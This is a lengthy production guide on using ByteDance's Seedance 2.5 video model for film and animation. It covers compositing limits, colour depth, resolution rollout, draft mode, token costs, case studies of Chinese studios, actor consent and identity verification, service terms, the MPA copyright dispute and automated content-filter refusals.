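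Hand-drawn animation has a further problem because Seedance merges the lines, flat colours and background into a single picture. Artists normally keep these on separate layers so that they can change the colour of a coat without redrawing it. A 2D studio can still use a generated clip as a moving reference to draw over, or use Seedance for an occasional shot of sea or clouds. The merging matters less for short online dramas, because their makers rarely return to a shot after approving it.

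### Effects work without a matte

A compositor working on live action needs separate layers, and Seedance doesn't return mattes. Some elements don't need one. Sparks, flames and lens flares add light to whatever is behind them, so the compositor can generate them on black and add the two pictures together:

*Y* = *P* + *E*

*P* is the filmed plate, *E* is the generated element and *Y* is the result. Where *E* is zero, the plate doesn't change. If Seedance's black is 0.02 instead of zero, the whole shot becomes slightly brighter, so the compositor should first subtract 0.02 from *E*. This method doesn't work for smoke or dust, which also hide what is behind them.

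An animation studio can also render an exact matte for each character from the 3D scene it used for the fine white model. If Seedance follows the white model closely, Marit's matte from Blender will roughly fit the generated Marit. With a softened edge, the matte may be good enough to darken her coat or warm her face, but it won't be good enough to cut out her hair, because the loose hairs exist only in Seedance's version. The artist has to check the fit on every clip, since most clips in Tang and colleagues' tests failed at least one structural check.

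Besides mattes, a conventional 3D render can store direct light, reflections and depth as separate images, so a compositor can dim the reflection in a lantern's glass without changing the flame. That flexibility is a strong reason to keep using a conventional renderer for a lead character in a long film. A background such as the sea is a better candidate for generation.

### Exact length and repeatable revisions

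By the finishing stage, the editor has usually locked the film, so each shot has a fixed number of frames. Scenario accepts only whole-second lengths for a new clip, but the user can request a clip slightly longer than the edit needs and trim it.

Editors like to have spare frames, called *handles*, at each end of a shot to leave room for a dissolve or a late change. A 15-second shot with half a second at each end needs a 16-second clip, which costs about 7% more. Handles also allow for small differences in the frame count. Segmind's *Seedance 2.5 Pricing* counts 24 frames a second plus one, so a 15-second clip may contain 361 frames instead of 360.

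Edits carry more risk because a locked shot could come back seven frames short. The editor should send Seedance the shot with its handles (extra frames at each end) instead of the trimmed version. This fixes the length but not any drift in the middle of the shot.

Animation studios expect to be able to reopen a shot months later, change one thing and render the rest exactly as before. This is difficult on Scenario, which has no seed setting and tells users to keep the full prompt and references for reproducibility. With these, a team can try again under similar conditions but won't get the same take, so a production should store every approved render at the highest quality the service offers.

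### Colour depth and colour space

Colour depth is the number of steps between black and full brightness in each colour channel. An 8-bit file has 256 steps and a 10-bit file has 1,024. If a dusk sky brightens from 20% to 25% of full brightness across a frame 3,840 pixels wide, the change covers about 13 steps in 8 bits, so each band of identical colour is about 300 pixels wide. In 10 bits it covers about 51 steps, and the bands are about 75 pixels wide. When a colourist raises the contrast, the edges of the 8-bit bands become visible much sooner.

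A colour space defines which real colour a set of numbers stands for. Without conversion, the same numbers look more saturated on a wide-range cinema projector than on an ordinary television. Scenario documents its 4K output as 10-bit HEVC and recommends MOV for grading because of its "higher color fidelity", but it names no colour space.

A production can easily test whether an edit changes colours in the rest of the frame. It can put a standard colour chart in the source video, request an edit elsewhere in the frame, and measure whether the chart's patches have the same values in the output.

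The uncertainty matters more in live action. Film cameras often record in a *log* format, a flat, greyish picture that preserves detail in very bright areas. Seedance might treat that greyness as fog or a deliberate style. Converting the footage to normal display colour before upload avoids this but can lose the bright detail.

Suppose the centre of the lantern's flame is four times as bright as white paper and its edge is 1.5 times as bright. A simple display file stores both as 1.0, its maximum. If the colourist reduces the exposure to a quarter, the camera original gives 1.0 and 0.375, and the shape of the flame appears. The display file gives 0.25 for both, so the flame becomes a flat grey patch. Using ten bits for the display file doesn't help, because it still doesn't record values above 1.0.

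Animation studios can render their own images with the full range of brightness, so they have the same problem once a shot has been through Seedance. They have more freedom to avoid it than a live-action editor, who has to match a generated shot to the camera footage on either side. An art director can design a whole animated film to suit a narrower range.

### From 720p at launch to 4K in November

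In June, The Next Web reported that the model would generate native 4K video with 10-bit colour. 第一财经's *火山引擎上线Seedance 2.5 API服务* (2026) confirms that Volcano Engine opened the API on 7 August. The output tiers available to professionals that month were only 480p and 720p, according to BytePlus's published tiers as CometAPI reproduces them.

ByteDance's own advertising didn't always reflect this. *Seedance 2.5 for Filmmaker Client Work*, a page from CapCut, the company's video editor, describes the model as "now live" and offers native 4K clips ready for clients. "Now live" suggests that the page dates from the launch. If so, it advertised a version that wasn't yet on sale.

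As of 28 August, the reseller APIYI (2026) listed 1080p but not 4K. It delivered 1080p video in H.265 and lower resolutions in H.264, an older compression format.

The 4K version began as a small trial. On 22 October, 钛媒体's *火山引擎启动Seedance 2.5 4K 企业试用* reported that Volcano Engine was supplying it to 20 studios and directors worldwide for use on particular works. 凤凰网's *火山引擎发布Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) dates the formal release to 23 October, still for selected business customers. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) also reports the trial and says the 4K version raises the maximum resolution from 1080p.

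The restriction lasted less than a month. Volcano Engine opened the 4K API to everyone on 16 November, according to 凤凰网's *火山引擎宣布Seedance 2.5 4K API全面开放* (2026).

| Resolution | Pixels | Compared with 720p | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 720p | 1,280 × 720 | 1 | August |
| 1080p | 1,920 × 1,080 | 2.25 times | By 28 August |
| 4K | 3,840 × 2,160 | 9 times | Trial in October, open on 16 November |

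Volcano Engine says the 4K version produces a larger picture and also learned more about facial expressions and small movements through special training. 杨 (2026), in *字节火山引擎发布 Seedance 2.5 4K 模型*, reports that film customers tested it on dialogue scenes, where small reactions came through more fully and viewers could more easily read the emotions behind the lines. Another customer praised its perspective at different focal lengths and its gradual background blur, which looked like that of a real cinema lens with a wide aperture.

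These details are encouraging because small reactions are the easiest thing for a green-screen edit or a changed line of dialogue to damage. But Volcano Engine chose the customers and passed on their comments without naming them.

The company also says the 4K version better preserves the sharpness and colour of uploaded material, including small print on posters and packaging. In a guide updated a week after the API opened, Scenario still tells users to add logos, prices and captions afterwards, which is safer for product shots.

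Seedance's 4K is the television standard. A 4K cinema file in the common 1.85:1 format is 3,996 pixels wide, so the finishing team has to enlarge the picture by about 4% and trim a little from the top and bottom. Viewers are unlikely to notice this adjustment. They are more likely to notice a face that changes between shots, especially at higher resolution.

### How draft mode works

In draft mode, the user generates a 480p preview. If the preview is good, the user chooses "Finalize" to get the same clip in 1080p or 4K. On Scenario, this option is available for seven days.

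Accounts of the second step differ. Scenario says the model finalizes the preview without generating it again, so "the clip you approved is the clip you get". 钛媒体 reports that a film studio in the trial described generating the shot again in 4K once it had a satisfactory 480p version. Both could be loose descriptions of the same process. In Seedance 1.0, a second model added detail to a finished low-resolution video, which would keep the action while generating new pixels. ByteDance hasn't said whether 2.5 does this.

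If Scenario is right, draft mode keeps the same take when the user changes the resolution. That would solve part of the problem 曹芸's animation team in Hangzhou had in August, when a prompt that worked at low resolution gave a different shot at high resolution. But draft mode doesn't let the user keep the take while changing a detail in the shot, such as a coat.

A draft is also a poor guide to subtle acting. A face that fills 5% of the frame's width is 43 pixels across in a 480p draft and 192 in the 4K final. The draft can show whether Marit reaches the door on time and whether the camera follows her, but a half-smile that might be the reason to choose one take over another may not be visible until the studio has paid for the final.

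The seven-day limit on drafts is too short for a film's schedule. If the director approves a draft in March and the editor locks the scene in May, the draft will have expired by then. A production should finalize a take once it is fairly sure of using it, even if the edit isn't finished.

### The cost of four attempts

BytePlus charges by the token, which for video is a measure of picture size and length:

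tokens = width × height × frames per second × seconds / 1,024

One second of video at 720p uses 1,280 × 720 × 24 / 1,024 = 21,600 tokens. CometAPI lists BytePlus's rates as $10.70 per million tokens for a request without video input and $6.40 for a request with it. A 15-second shot at 720p uses 324,000 tokens and costs $3.47 without video input.

BytePlus bills for the length of the white model as well as the length of the output. It counts a 15-second shot with a 15-second white model as 30 seconds, or 648,000 tokens. At the lower rate, this costs $4.15, which is 68 cents (about 20%) more than the same shot without the white model. Segmind says this kind of billing covers the full length of every reference video, even if the prompt uses only two seconds of it, so it is worth trimming the files first.

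(The lower rate doesn't make a very short reference video a way to save money. Atlas Cloud's *Seedance 2.5 API Pricing Compared* says BytePlus sets a minimum charge for requests with video. The cheapest published five-second example at 720p costs $1.244 with video and $1.156 without.)

The rates for 1080p and 4K have to be estimated from resellers' prices. Segmind charges about 5% more than BytePlus at 480p and 720p. If it also charges 5% more at 1080p, BytePlus's rate is about $11.70 per million tokens without video input and $7.00 with it. Scenario's prices match BytePlus's at 480p, 720p and 1080p if each Scenario credit is worth half a cent. If the same is true at 4K, the rate is about $4.70 per million tokens without video input and perhaps $2.80 with it. Because this rate is lower, 4K costs only 1.6 times as much as 1080p, although it has four times as many pixels.

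A 15-second draft costs $1.54, or $1.84 with the white model, the same as an ordinary 480p render. Scenario charges separately for finalizing a draft and shows the price beforehand. The table uses an assumed price for finalizing, equal to that of an ordinary render, including the charge for the white model.

| Final version | White model | Four full renders | Four drafts and one final |
|---|---|---|---|
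| 720p | None | $14 | Not offered |
| 720p | 15 seconds | $17 | Not offered |
| 1080p | None | $34 | $15 |
| 1080p | 15 seconds | $41 | $18 |
| 4K | None | $55 | $20 |
| 4K | 15 seconds | $65 | $24 |

On these estimates, draft mode cuts the cost of four attempts at 1080p or 4K by more than half, and it saves money even with two attempts. If the first attempt is good enough, drafting adds an unnecessary $1.54.

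Hosts add their own margins, which are sometimes large. Without its reference videos, the 20-second lighthouse scene costs $9.46 on fal and would cost $4.62 at BytePlus's rate. Atlas Cloud charges only for the length of the output, so it could suit a studio that uses a white model for every shot, depending on Atlas Cloud's price per second.

Four attempts may also be optimistic. According to 市象, the makers of *Hell Grind*, an AI feature film, generated more than 16,000 video clips for its first 22 minutes and used 253 shots. That is about 63 clips per shot. If every clip had been five seconds long and billed at BytePlus's 720p price, the clips would have cost about $18,500, or $73 a shot. Some were presumably experiments rather than attempts at a particular shot, and 市象 doesn't say which model made them.

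$18,500 is very little money by the standards of feature animation. Paying people to watch 16,000 clips and choose 253 to keep probably costs more.

### What named productions have done

Public accounts of Seedance 2.5 in production mostly cover the model as a whole, and few describe a particular control. When ByteDance launched it, the partners 张 named were manufacturers and robotics companies, with no film studio among them. The closest to animation was XCMG, a construction machinery maker, which used Seedance for training videos to reduce the cost of filming and 3D animation. The article gives no figure for the saving.

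The film industry's use is harder to trace. 钛媒体 reported in October that about 20 works were using the 4K version, including an unnamed film from a major international franchise and an unnamed top-tier series due on Chinese satellite television as early as November.

The most informative accounts come from 市象, which interviewed or followed several Chinese teams in August.

*被裁掉的女孩* ("The Girl Who Was Laid Off") is a short drama with realistic AI-generated actors. Three people made most of the first six episodes with LibTV, a fairly basic AI video tool, and the first season passed 300 million plays on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. For the second season, the team moved to Seedance 2.5 through 小云雀, a ByteDance service. Viewers liked that season much less, complaining about a weaker heroine, foolish plot turns and character movements that looked more artificial.

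Seedance isn't to blame for all of this, because the team was releasing episodes faster and had less time for both the script and the new tool. The season shows that a better model can't make up for a rushed script, and that the team behind a successful series may not have time to learn the model's controls.

曹芸's company was more ambitious and hoped that AI could replace part of the modelling, rigging and rendering for its cinema film. After about six months it had some 20 minutes of film. At first the company hardly limited what its artists spent on generation. As costs rose, it gave each employee a fixed allowance, and going over the allowance or producing shots that weren't used in the film counted against their performance. The company also lowered its target resolution from 4K to 1080p.

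That allowance helps explain why the team abandoned 2.5 for 2.0. Artists will waste some clips while learning to write precise camera and lighting instructions, and at this company they paid for those clips themselves. A studio that budgets for a few weeks of failed tests might have kept the newer model. It would still have had trouble matching one shot to the next, as the team did with both versions.

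A third team, the small Zhengzhou company where 小余 works, makes animated short dramas as a subcontractor several layers below the client. It uses Seedance 2.5 more narrowly, for the shots that make the strongest impression, such as a character's first close-up or a large establishing view. These shots go into the sample that wins the contract and helps set its price. For most of the remaining story, the company goes back to Seedance 2.0 or something cheaper.

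The company receives about 500 yuan for each finished minute, although clients expect quality that used to cost 1,000 or more. According to 凤凰网's *消息称Seedance 2.5将于今日下午两点开放API公测* (2026), Seedance 2.5 costs 70 yuan per million tokens in China without video input, up from 46 for Seedance 2.0 at 720p. A minute at 720p uses 1,296,000 tokens and costs about 91 yuan, so five and a half attempts would use up the entire fee before the company had paid anyone. At the Seedance 2.0 rate, the fee would cover about eight attempts.

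One drawback of mixing models is that viewers may notice when the hero's skin and lighting change after the opening. The company evidently considers this acceptable in a drama with quick cuts that people watch on a phone, but a cinema audience would have more time to notice the change.

### Is the industry ready?

市象 argues from these cases that the model has improved faster than the industry's ability to use it. Short-drama makers find Seedance 2.5 too slow and expensive for a production line, while some traditional filmmakers see its control of light and space as a great advance. In 市象's view, people, costs and an immature production process now hold AI films back more than picture quality does.

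The article also describes a successful fantasy series, *归墟* ("Guixu"), which 泫九 made alone. 泫九 was new to AI drama but had more than ten years of experience in visual work, first in game art and then in e-commerce design and product advertising. The series collected nearly three million saves on 红果, ByteDance's short-drama app. 泫九 thinks the model determines whether someone can make a picture at all, while the picture's creator determines whether it is worth watching. The article doesn't say that *归墟* used Seedance 2.5, so the series is better evidence for the value of visual training than for any of the controls.

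Part of the argument is out of date, because ByteDance has since added draft mode and opened 1080p and 4K. A team like 曹芸's can now test cheaply and keep the approved take when rendering it at higher resolution. Those releases don't address her main complaint, that a good shot may not match the dozens around it. The subcontractor's difficulty would remain even with a perfect model, because competitors could use the same one and clients would raise their expectations.

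市象's evidence is also narrow. Two of its main examples are employees of struggling companies, and a well-run studio with experienced directors might have reported something different. But the employees' accounts are more specific than the anonymous praise from the 4K trial, with details about money, resolution and what they gave up.

ByteDance appears to be addressing the missing production process with Seedance Studio, a platform it was testing internally in August. Jimeng and Doubao mainly produce individual clips, whereas Seedance Studio covers planning, generating material, revising and assembling the finished work. Keeping all of a film's references, prompts and approved takes in one place would help a team with dozens of shots to match. 市象 doesn't mention any way to exchange layers or 3D scenes with other software, so an animation studio would still have to keep its Blender or Maya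 files alongside the platform.

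## Rights, consent and content checks

A real woman plays Marit in the live-action version of the harbour shot. Before the production uploads her plate, it needs her consent for a model to regenerate her face and movements, and a host that will accept the footage. It also needs to know whether the film's buyer allows the result. A drawn Marit avoids the face rules, but the production still has to consider the rights of the artist who designed her and the actor who speaks her lines.

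| File | What to settle before upload | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Actor's plate | Consent to regenerate her, and permission from anyone else in view | Face detection |
| Voice recording | Consent to new words or languages in that voice | Audio checks |
| Character design | Written transfer of rights from the artist | Filters for famous characters or realistic faces |
| White model | Licences for bought 3D models and recorded movement | Usually few |

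Consent to a recording session doesn't cover the voice edits that Seedance offers, such as changing an actor's "Hold it level" to "Keep it steady" in her own voice. Licences for bought 3D models also need checking, since some forbid use with generative AI.

### Real faces and voices

ByteDance restricted the use of real people's likenesses shortly before it officially launched Seedance 2.0. After a public outcry, it suspended a feature that could produce a person's voice from a photo of their face, as TechNode's *ByteDance suspends Seedance 2.0 feature that turns facial photos into personal voices* (2026) reports. Jimeng's operators also stopped accepting realistic photos and videos of people as references. Jimeng and Doubao added a live check in which users record their own face and voice.

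Similar rules followed abroad. CapCut blocks input images that contain real faces or copyrighted characters, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*. BytePlus barred realistic faces as source material for Seedance 2.0, but approved customers could use a library of more than 10,000 virtual people or obtain explicit permission from real people, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance rolls out Seedance 2.0 to 100 countries*.

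Version 2.5 doesn't seem to have relaxed this. APIYI says both versions handle faces the same way, and that neither accepts a realistic photograph of a real person directly as a first frame or reference. According to its documentation, users can put anime and other stylised characters straight into a request, but must first register realistic AI-generated people, because the detector may mistake them for real ones. Real people have to pass an identity check.

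The hand-painted Marit should therefore not be blocked, but a semi-realistic 3D character might be. For 2.0, invideo's *Create with Seedance 2.0* recommends an illustrated or 3D-rendered style to avoid blocked faces, though a detector could still flag a very lifelike render.

Other hosts describe the restriction more loosely. Wiro, which offers 2.5, warns that the provider "may sometimes reject human faces" in both images and videos. Cloudflare has a setting that sends pictures of virtual characters through ByteDance's trusted library, but it covers only images, so it wouldn't help with a green-screen plate or a source video for an edit.

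The rules for voices are less clear than those for faces. Seedance 2.5 accepts voice recordings as references, but the hosts warn mainly about faces. A service that accepts a recording hasn't checked whether the actor agreed to this use, so the production still needs her written consent.

### How an actor gets verified

The actor has to take part in the check herself. In the procedure APIYI describes, she scans a code with her phone and passes facial recognition through an account with Volcano Engine. The production receives an identifier for her file group and uploads her photographs, videos and recordings there, and the service compares the faces. Each accepted file gets an asset ID, which replaces the ordinary link in a Seedance request. She doesn't have to repeat the check for a new costume or hairstyle.

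YingTu, a third-party blog, describes a similar process for BytePlus's own library, starting with an invitation that the actor confirms. According to AllToken's *Portrait API*, another reseller's documentation, the verification link lasts only about 120 seconds, so emailing it to an agent won't work. The costume fitting is a good time for the verification, because the actor is there with her phone and the production has time to find another method if the check fails.

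Verification suits a shot with one contracted actor. A dead performer can't pass a live check, which probably rules out archive footage. A plate of Marit and Ines together may also cause trouble, because each group of files belongs to one person, and a street full of extras would be worse. The production should test such a plate before the shoot or film the extras from behind.

MindStudio, which sells AI tools, describes another scheme in which actors and studios license their assets through ByteDance and receive a share of the usage fees. MindStudio gives no rates, and ByteDance's other material on Seedance 2.5 doesn't mention the scheme, so a production shouldn't rely on it.

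### Ownership, storage and training

The terms depend heavily on which service a production uses, even among ByteDance's own products. CapCut users in the United States contract with TikTok USDS Joint Venture, the company set up to run TikTok there, according to Too Long Didn't Read's *CapCut Terms of Service* (2026). Somantix Ledger's *CapCut Dreamina Privacy Policy* reports that control of Dreamina's data moved to a ByteDance company in Singapore, with storage in the United States, Singapore and Malaysia. The policy's effective date stayed the same, so a producer checking only the date would have missed the change. Saving a dated copy of the terms gives the production a record to show a buyer later.

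The 2025 terms quoted in neogeoq's *CapCut video editing app's new terms spark rights concerns* (2025) give CapCut an irrevocable, perpetual licence to modify, publish and distribute uploads, and to pass those rights to others. CapCut said in June 2025 that it had never claimed ownership of users' work, but a company can take a licence this broad without owning the work. Pulse Advertising's *CapCut's Updated Terms* (2025) adds that the terms treat uploads as non-confidential, which alone is a good reason not to use a consumer account for an unreleased film.

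An August 2025 copy of Dreamina's US privacy policy also allows the company to use data to train and improve its models. The policy covers features of the uploads, including the position of faces and the nature of the audio.

Business customers get much better terms on training. Opper, a reseller, says BytePlus doesn't train on customer data but keeps prompts and outputs for up to 180 days to monitor abuse. Opper calls this "zero data retention with abuse monitoring", which may understate how much is stored. Resellers can also store files themselves, so a production needs to check the policy of every company that handles its files. Apiframe's *Seedance API* keeps generated media for 90 days and subjects outputs to ByteDance's terms, while Together AI advertises American infrastructure and no retention by default for the ByteDance models it hosts.

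### The studios' dispute with ByteDance

Seedance 2.0 became notorious for a realistic clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. Disney, Warner Bros. Discovery, Paramount Skydance, Netflix and Sony sent ByteDance letters demanding that it stop infringing their copyright. On 20 February the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the major Hollywood studios, sent a similar letter, its first to a major AI company, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

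The studios objected to both Seedance's output and its training data. According to ArcaMax, Disney called the use of its characters a "virtual smash-and-grab", and Warner Bros. argued that ByteDance had deliberately trained on its material. Sony wanted its work removed from the training data, according to No Film School's *Sony Joins Revolt Against Seedance 2.0 Over AI Copyright Infringement*. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA condemned the unauthorised use of its members' voices and likenesses. In March, two US senators urged ByteDance to shut the model down.

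ByteDance said it respected intellectual property and would strengthen its safeguards. The Next Web reported that the company paused the international rollout in mid-March and resumed it through CapCut later that month, with face blocking, detection of copyrighted characters and C2PA labels. C2PA is a standard for attaching a record of a file's origin.

The MPA and ByteDance signed a memorandum of understanding on 17 August, about two weeks after the launch of 2.5. It covers Seedance and ByteDance's image model, Seedream, across services including CapCut and Dreamina. In their announcement, reproduced in Piracy Monitor's *Motion Picture Assn and Bytedance strike MOU for IP protection guidelines* (2026), the two sides credit 2.5 with continued advances in IP protection.

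Neither side has disclosed how the safeguards work. The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood's MPA* also notes that the pact isn't a licence and that it addresses the complaint about outputs far better than the one about training. It's hard to see what a studio has gained on training, since a filter that blocks a famous character from outputs doesn't remove that character's films from the training data.

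In March, *Seedance 2.0 sparks backlash* (2026), from the EU advice service IP Helpdesk, found no notable lawsuit over Seedance 2.0. In August, The Next Web wrote that the studios had chosen to negotiate instead of suing. Choosing a rival model doesn't necessarily avoid legal disputes with studios. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery have sued MiniMax, which makes H3, and the image generator Midjourney, according to TheWrap's *Disney Hits ByteDance With Cease-and-Desist*.

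The launch of 2.5 changed less for users than the pact might suggest. Dreamina (2026) lists invisible watermarks, C2PA records, visible AI labels, prompt blocking and technology to prevent unauthorised copies of protected characters, most of which had already come with the delayed release of 2.0. Dreamina's rollout list for 2.5 included Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America but not the United States, although it did offer Seedream there. A US production can reach the model through American hosts such as Runway and Cloudflare, but should confirm that the host's contract permits use in the United States.

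### What buyers and unions require

A streaming service that commissions a film can set stricter rules than the law does. Netflix published guidance for its production partners in August 2025, with five conditions for low-risk use of generative AI:

| Netflix's condition | How Seedance fits |
|---|---|
| The output doesn't copy identifiable features of material the production doesn't own | Depends on the shot, so someone has to check it |
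| The tool doesn't store, reuse or train on production data | The BytePlus route avoids training but not storage |
| The tool runs in a secure business environment where possible | A business contract may qualify, a consumer account probably won't |
| The material is temporary and won't appear in the finished programme | True of a pitch or previsualization |
| The tool doesn't replace performances or union work without consent | Depends on the actor and the edit |

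If a use meets all five conditions, telling the Netflix contact may be enough. Otherwise the production has to ask for guidance and may need written approval. A white-model preview of the harbour could be fairly easy to clear, but the same clip in the finished film would fail the fourth condition even if every person in it were invented, so it makes sense to ask before paying for a 4K version.

The usual starting point for performers' rights is the agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood actors' strike. *Actors Reach Accord on AI* explains that studios must get an actor's consent before using a generated likeness or performance, and must pay for it. The contract requires a reasonably specific description of the intended use, so "AI may be used in post-production" is a poor consent clause. That contract ran until 30 June 2026, so a production now has to check the terms in force.

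The 2023 contract made an exception for changes that leave a performance substantially as the actor recorded it. This could arguably cover putting dusk light on Marit's coat, but it wouldn't cover changing her line or making her wave at Ines. A green-screen edit is harder to judge if the production ordered it as relighting but it also altered her smile. Since Seedance regenerates the whole actor, consent should cover the possibility of such changes, and the actor or her agent could reasonably ask to approve close-ups.

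### Does a white model strengthen a copyright claim?

The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that, with the technology then available, prompts alone don't give users enough control to make them authors of the output. People can still claim their own contributions, including any work of theirs that remains perceptible in the output and their creative selection or arrangement of generated parts. Applicants for registration must disclose any generated material that is more than trivial and exclude it from their claim.

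In one case, an artist ran a hand drawing through an image generator, and the Copyright Office registered the result, but only for the parts of the drawing that remained clearly visible and separable from the generated additions. A white model resembles that drawing in some ways, since an animator makes it before the video model adds surfaces and light.

The argument in favour is strongest for a fine white model, because it contains the animator's choices of the characters' shapes, poses, gestures and timing rather than describing them as a prompt does. A viewer can see those choices in the finished clip, and laying the grey video over it, as in an ordinary quality check, would show this.

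The maker of a coarse white model has much less to claim copyright in. Once the cylinder has become Marit, only the movement remains: two people pass each other while the camera travels in a half circle. Copyright doesn't protect an idea or a filming technique, and an examiner could treat the cylinder video as a detailed instruction in video form. The maker could argue that the exact combination of paths, framing and timing is still a creative choice. That argument is more convincing if the video has several planned cuts and a more unusual arrangement, but the maker would still have to separate the human work from the generated work, and a camera movement is much harder to separate from the pixels than a pencil line is.

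Even a successful claim would be narrow. It might cover Marit's walk as the animator made it, but not the folds Seedance added to her coat. If Seedance ignored part of the white model, what it generated instead isn't the animator's work either. That happened in most of Tang and colleagues' test clips, so the claim will often have to exclude some of the movement or imagery.

Filmed performance is easier to protect because the plate is already a human-made film, with framing, light and acting. The production can protect that footage whatever Seedance does with it. How well the edited version is protected depends on how much of the footage remains perceptible. Replacing a grey wall behind a presenter leaves much of it visible. When an actor serves only as a motion reference for a cartoon fox, just her movements remain, and a claim based on those alone is much less certain.

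I think a fine white model or a plate strengthens a copyright claim substantially, and a coarse white model strengthens it a little. No US court appears to have ruled on a video made from a white model, so a buyer's lawyer may be more cautious. Original character drawings also help, because Marit's human-made design has its own protection. The script, the editing and a composer's score help too. A competitor might be free to reuse some of the generated sea from the lighthouse film, but not to copy the film itself.

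The service's terms can settle whether ByteDance or the user holds any rights in a clip, but they can't create copyright in material that the law doesn't protect. Adobe, whose Firefly service offers Seedance 2.0, warns in its terms that generated output may not be protectable. A production can at least keep dated evidence, including its Blender files, grey renders, original plates, drawings and prompts.

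### Automated refusals and the schedule

A content filter can refuse a request even when the production has all its permissions, because the filter can't verify them. A studio working on a licensed character could trigger the same check as someone copying it without permission. Ordinary scenes can also fail, like the railway farewell in AIX财经's test.

Large sets of references increase the risk. If the service wrongly flags each file with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* files stops the request is

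1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At an assumed error rate of 2% per file, a request with 11 files would fail about 20% of the time, and one with 50 files about 64% of the time. The real rates aren't public, and a file that fails once will probably fail again, but because more files make failure more likely, it is worth checking them separately before building a scene around them. For Seedance 2.0, PixMax's *Seedance 2.0 Multimodal Video Support* recommends doing this in batches for pictures and recordings of people.

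Retrying helps only if the refusal is partly random. APIYI warns that compressing an image, renaming it or moving it to another address doesn't change the face, so the production has to register the file or replace it. Switching hosts may not help either if the block comes from ByteDance.

Wiro can use AI to rewrite prompts, removing brands and other terms likely to trigger a content check. This setting is off by default. It keeps the reference tags but could change a carefully worded exclusion or camera instruction, and the clip might then fail for a different reason. For a planned shot, it is safer to find the problem phrase by hand.

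A team can estimate how much time it will lose to refusals from a small trial. Suppose a scene needs 160 usable generations and the service refuses one request in five. The team would have to send about 200 requests. Rewording and resending the 40 refused ones, at 15 minutes each, would take ten hours, which is manageable over a month. One close-up that the service refuses every time is a bigger problem if the actor has gone home and the crew has no clean plate to key.

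For any shot with a real face, the production should verify the actor and run a test plate before filming, and still film on green in case the service refuses the footage. The test is worth repeating during a long production because the rules can change quickly. In February, Jimeng stopped accepting realistic people as references and called the change urgent. A team halfway through a scene would have needed another method for its remaining shots.
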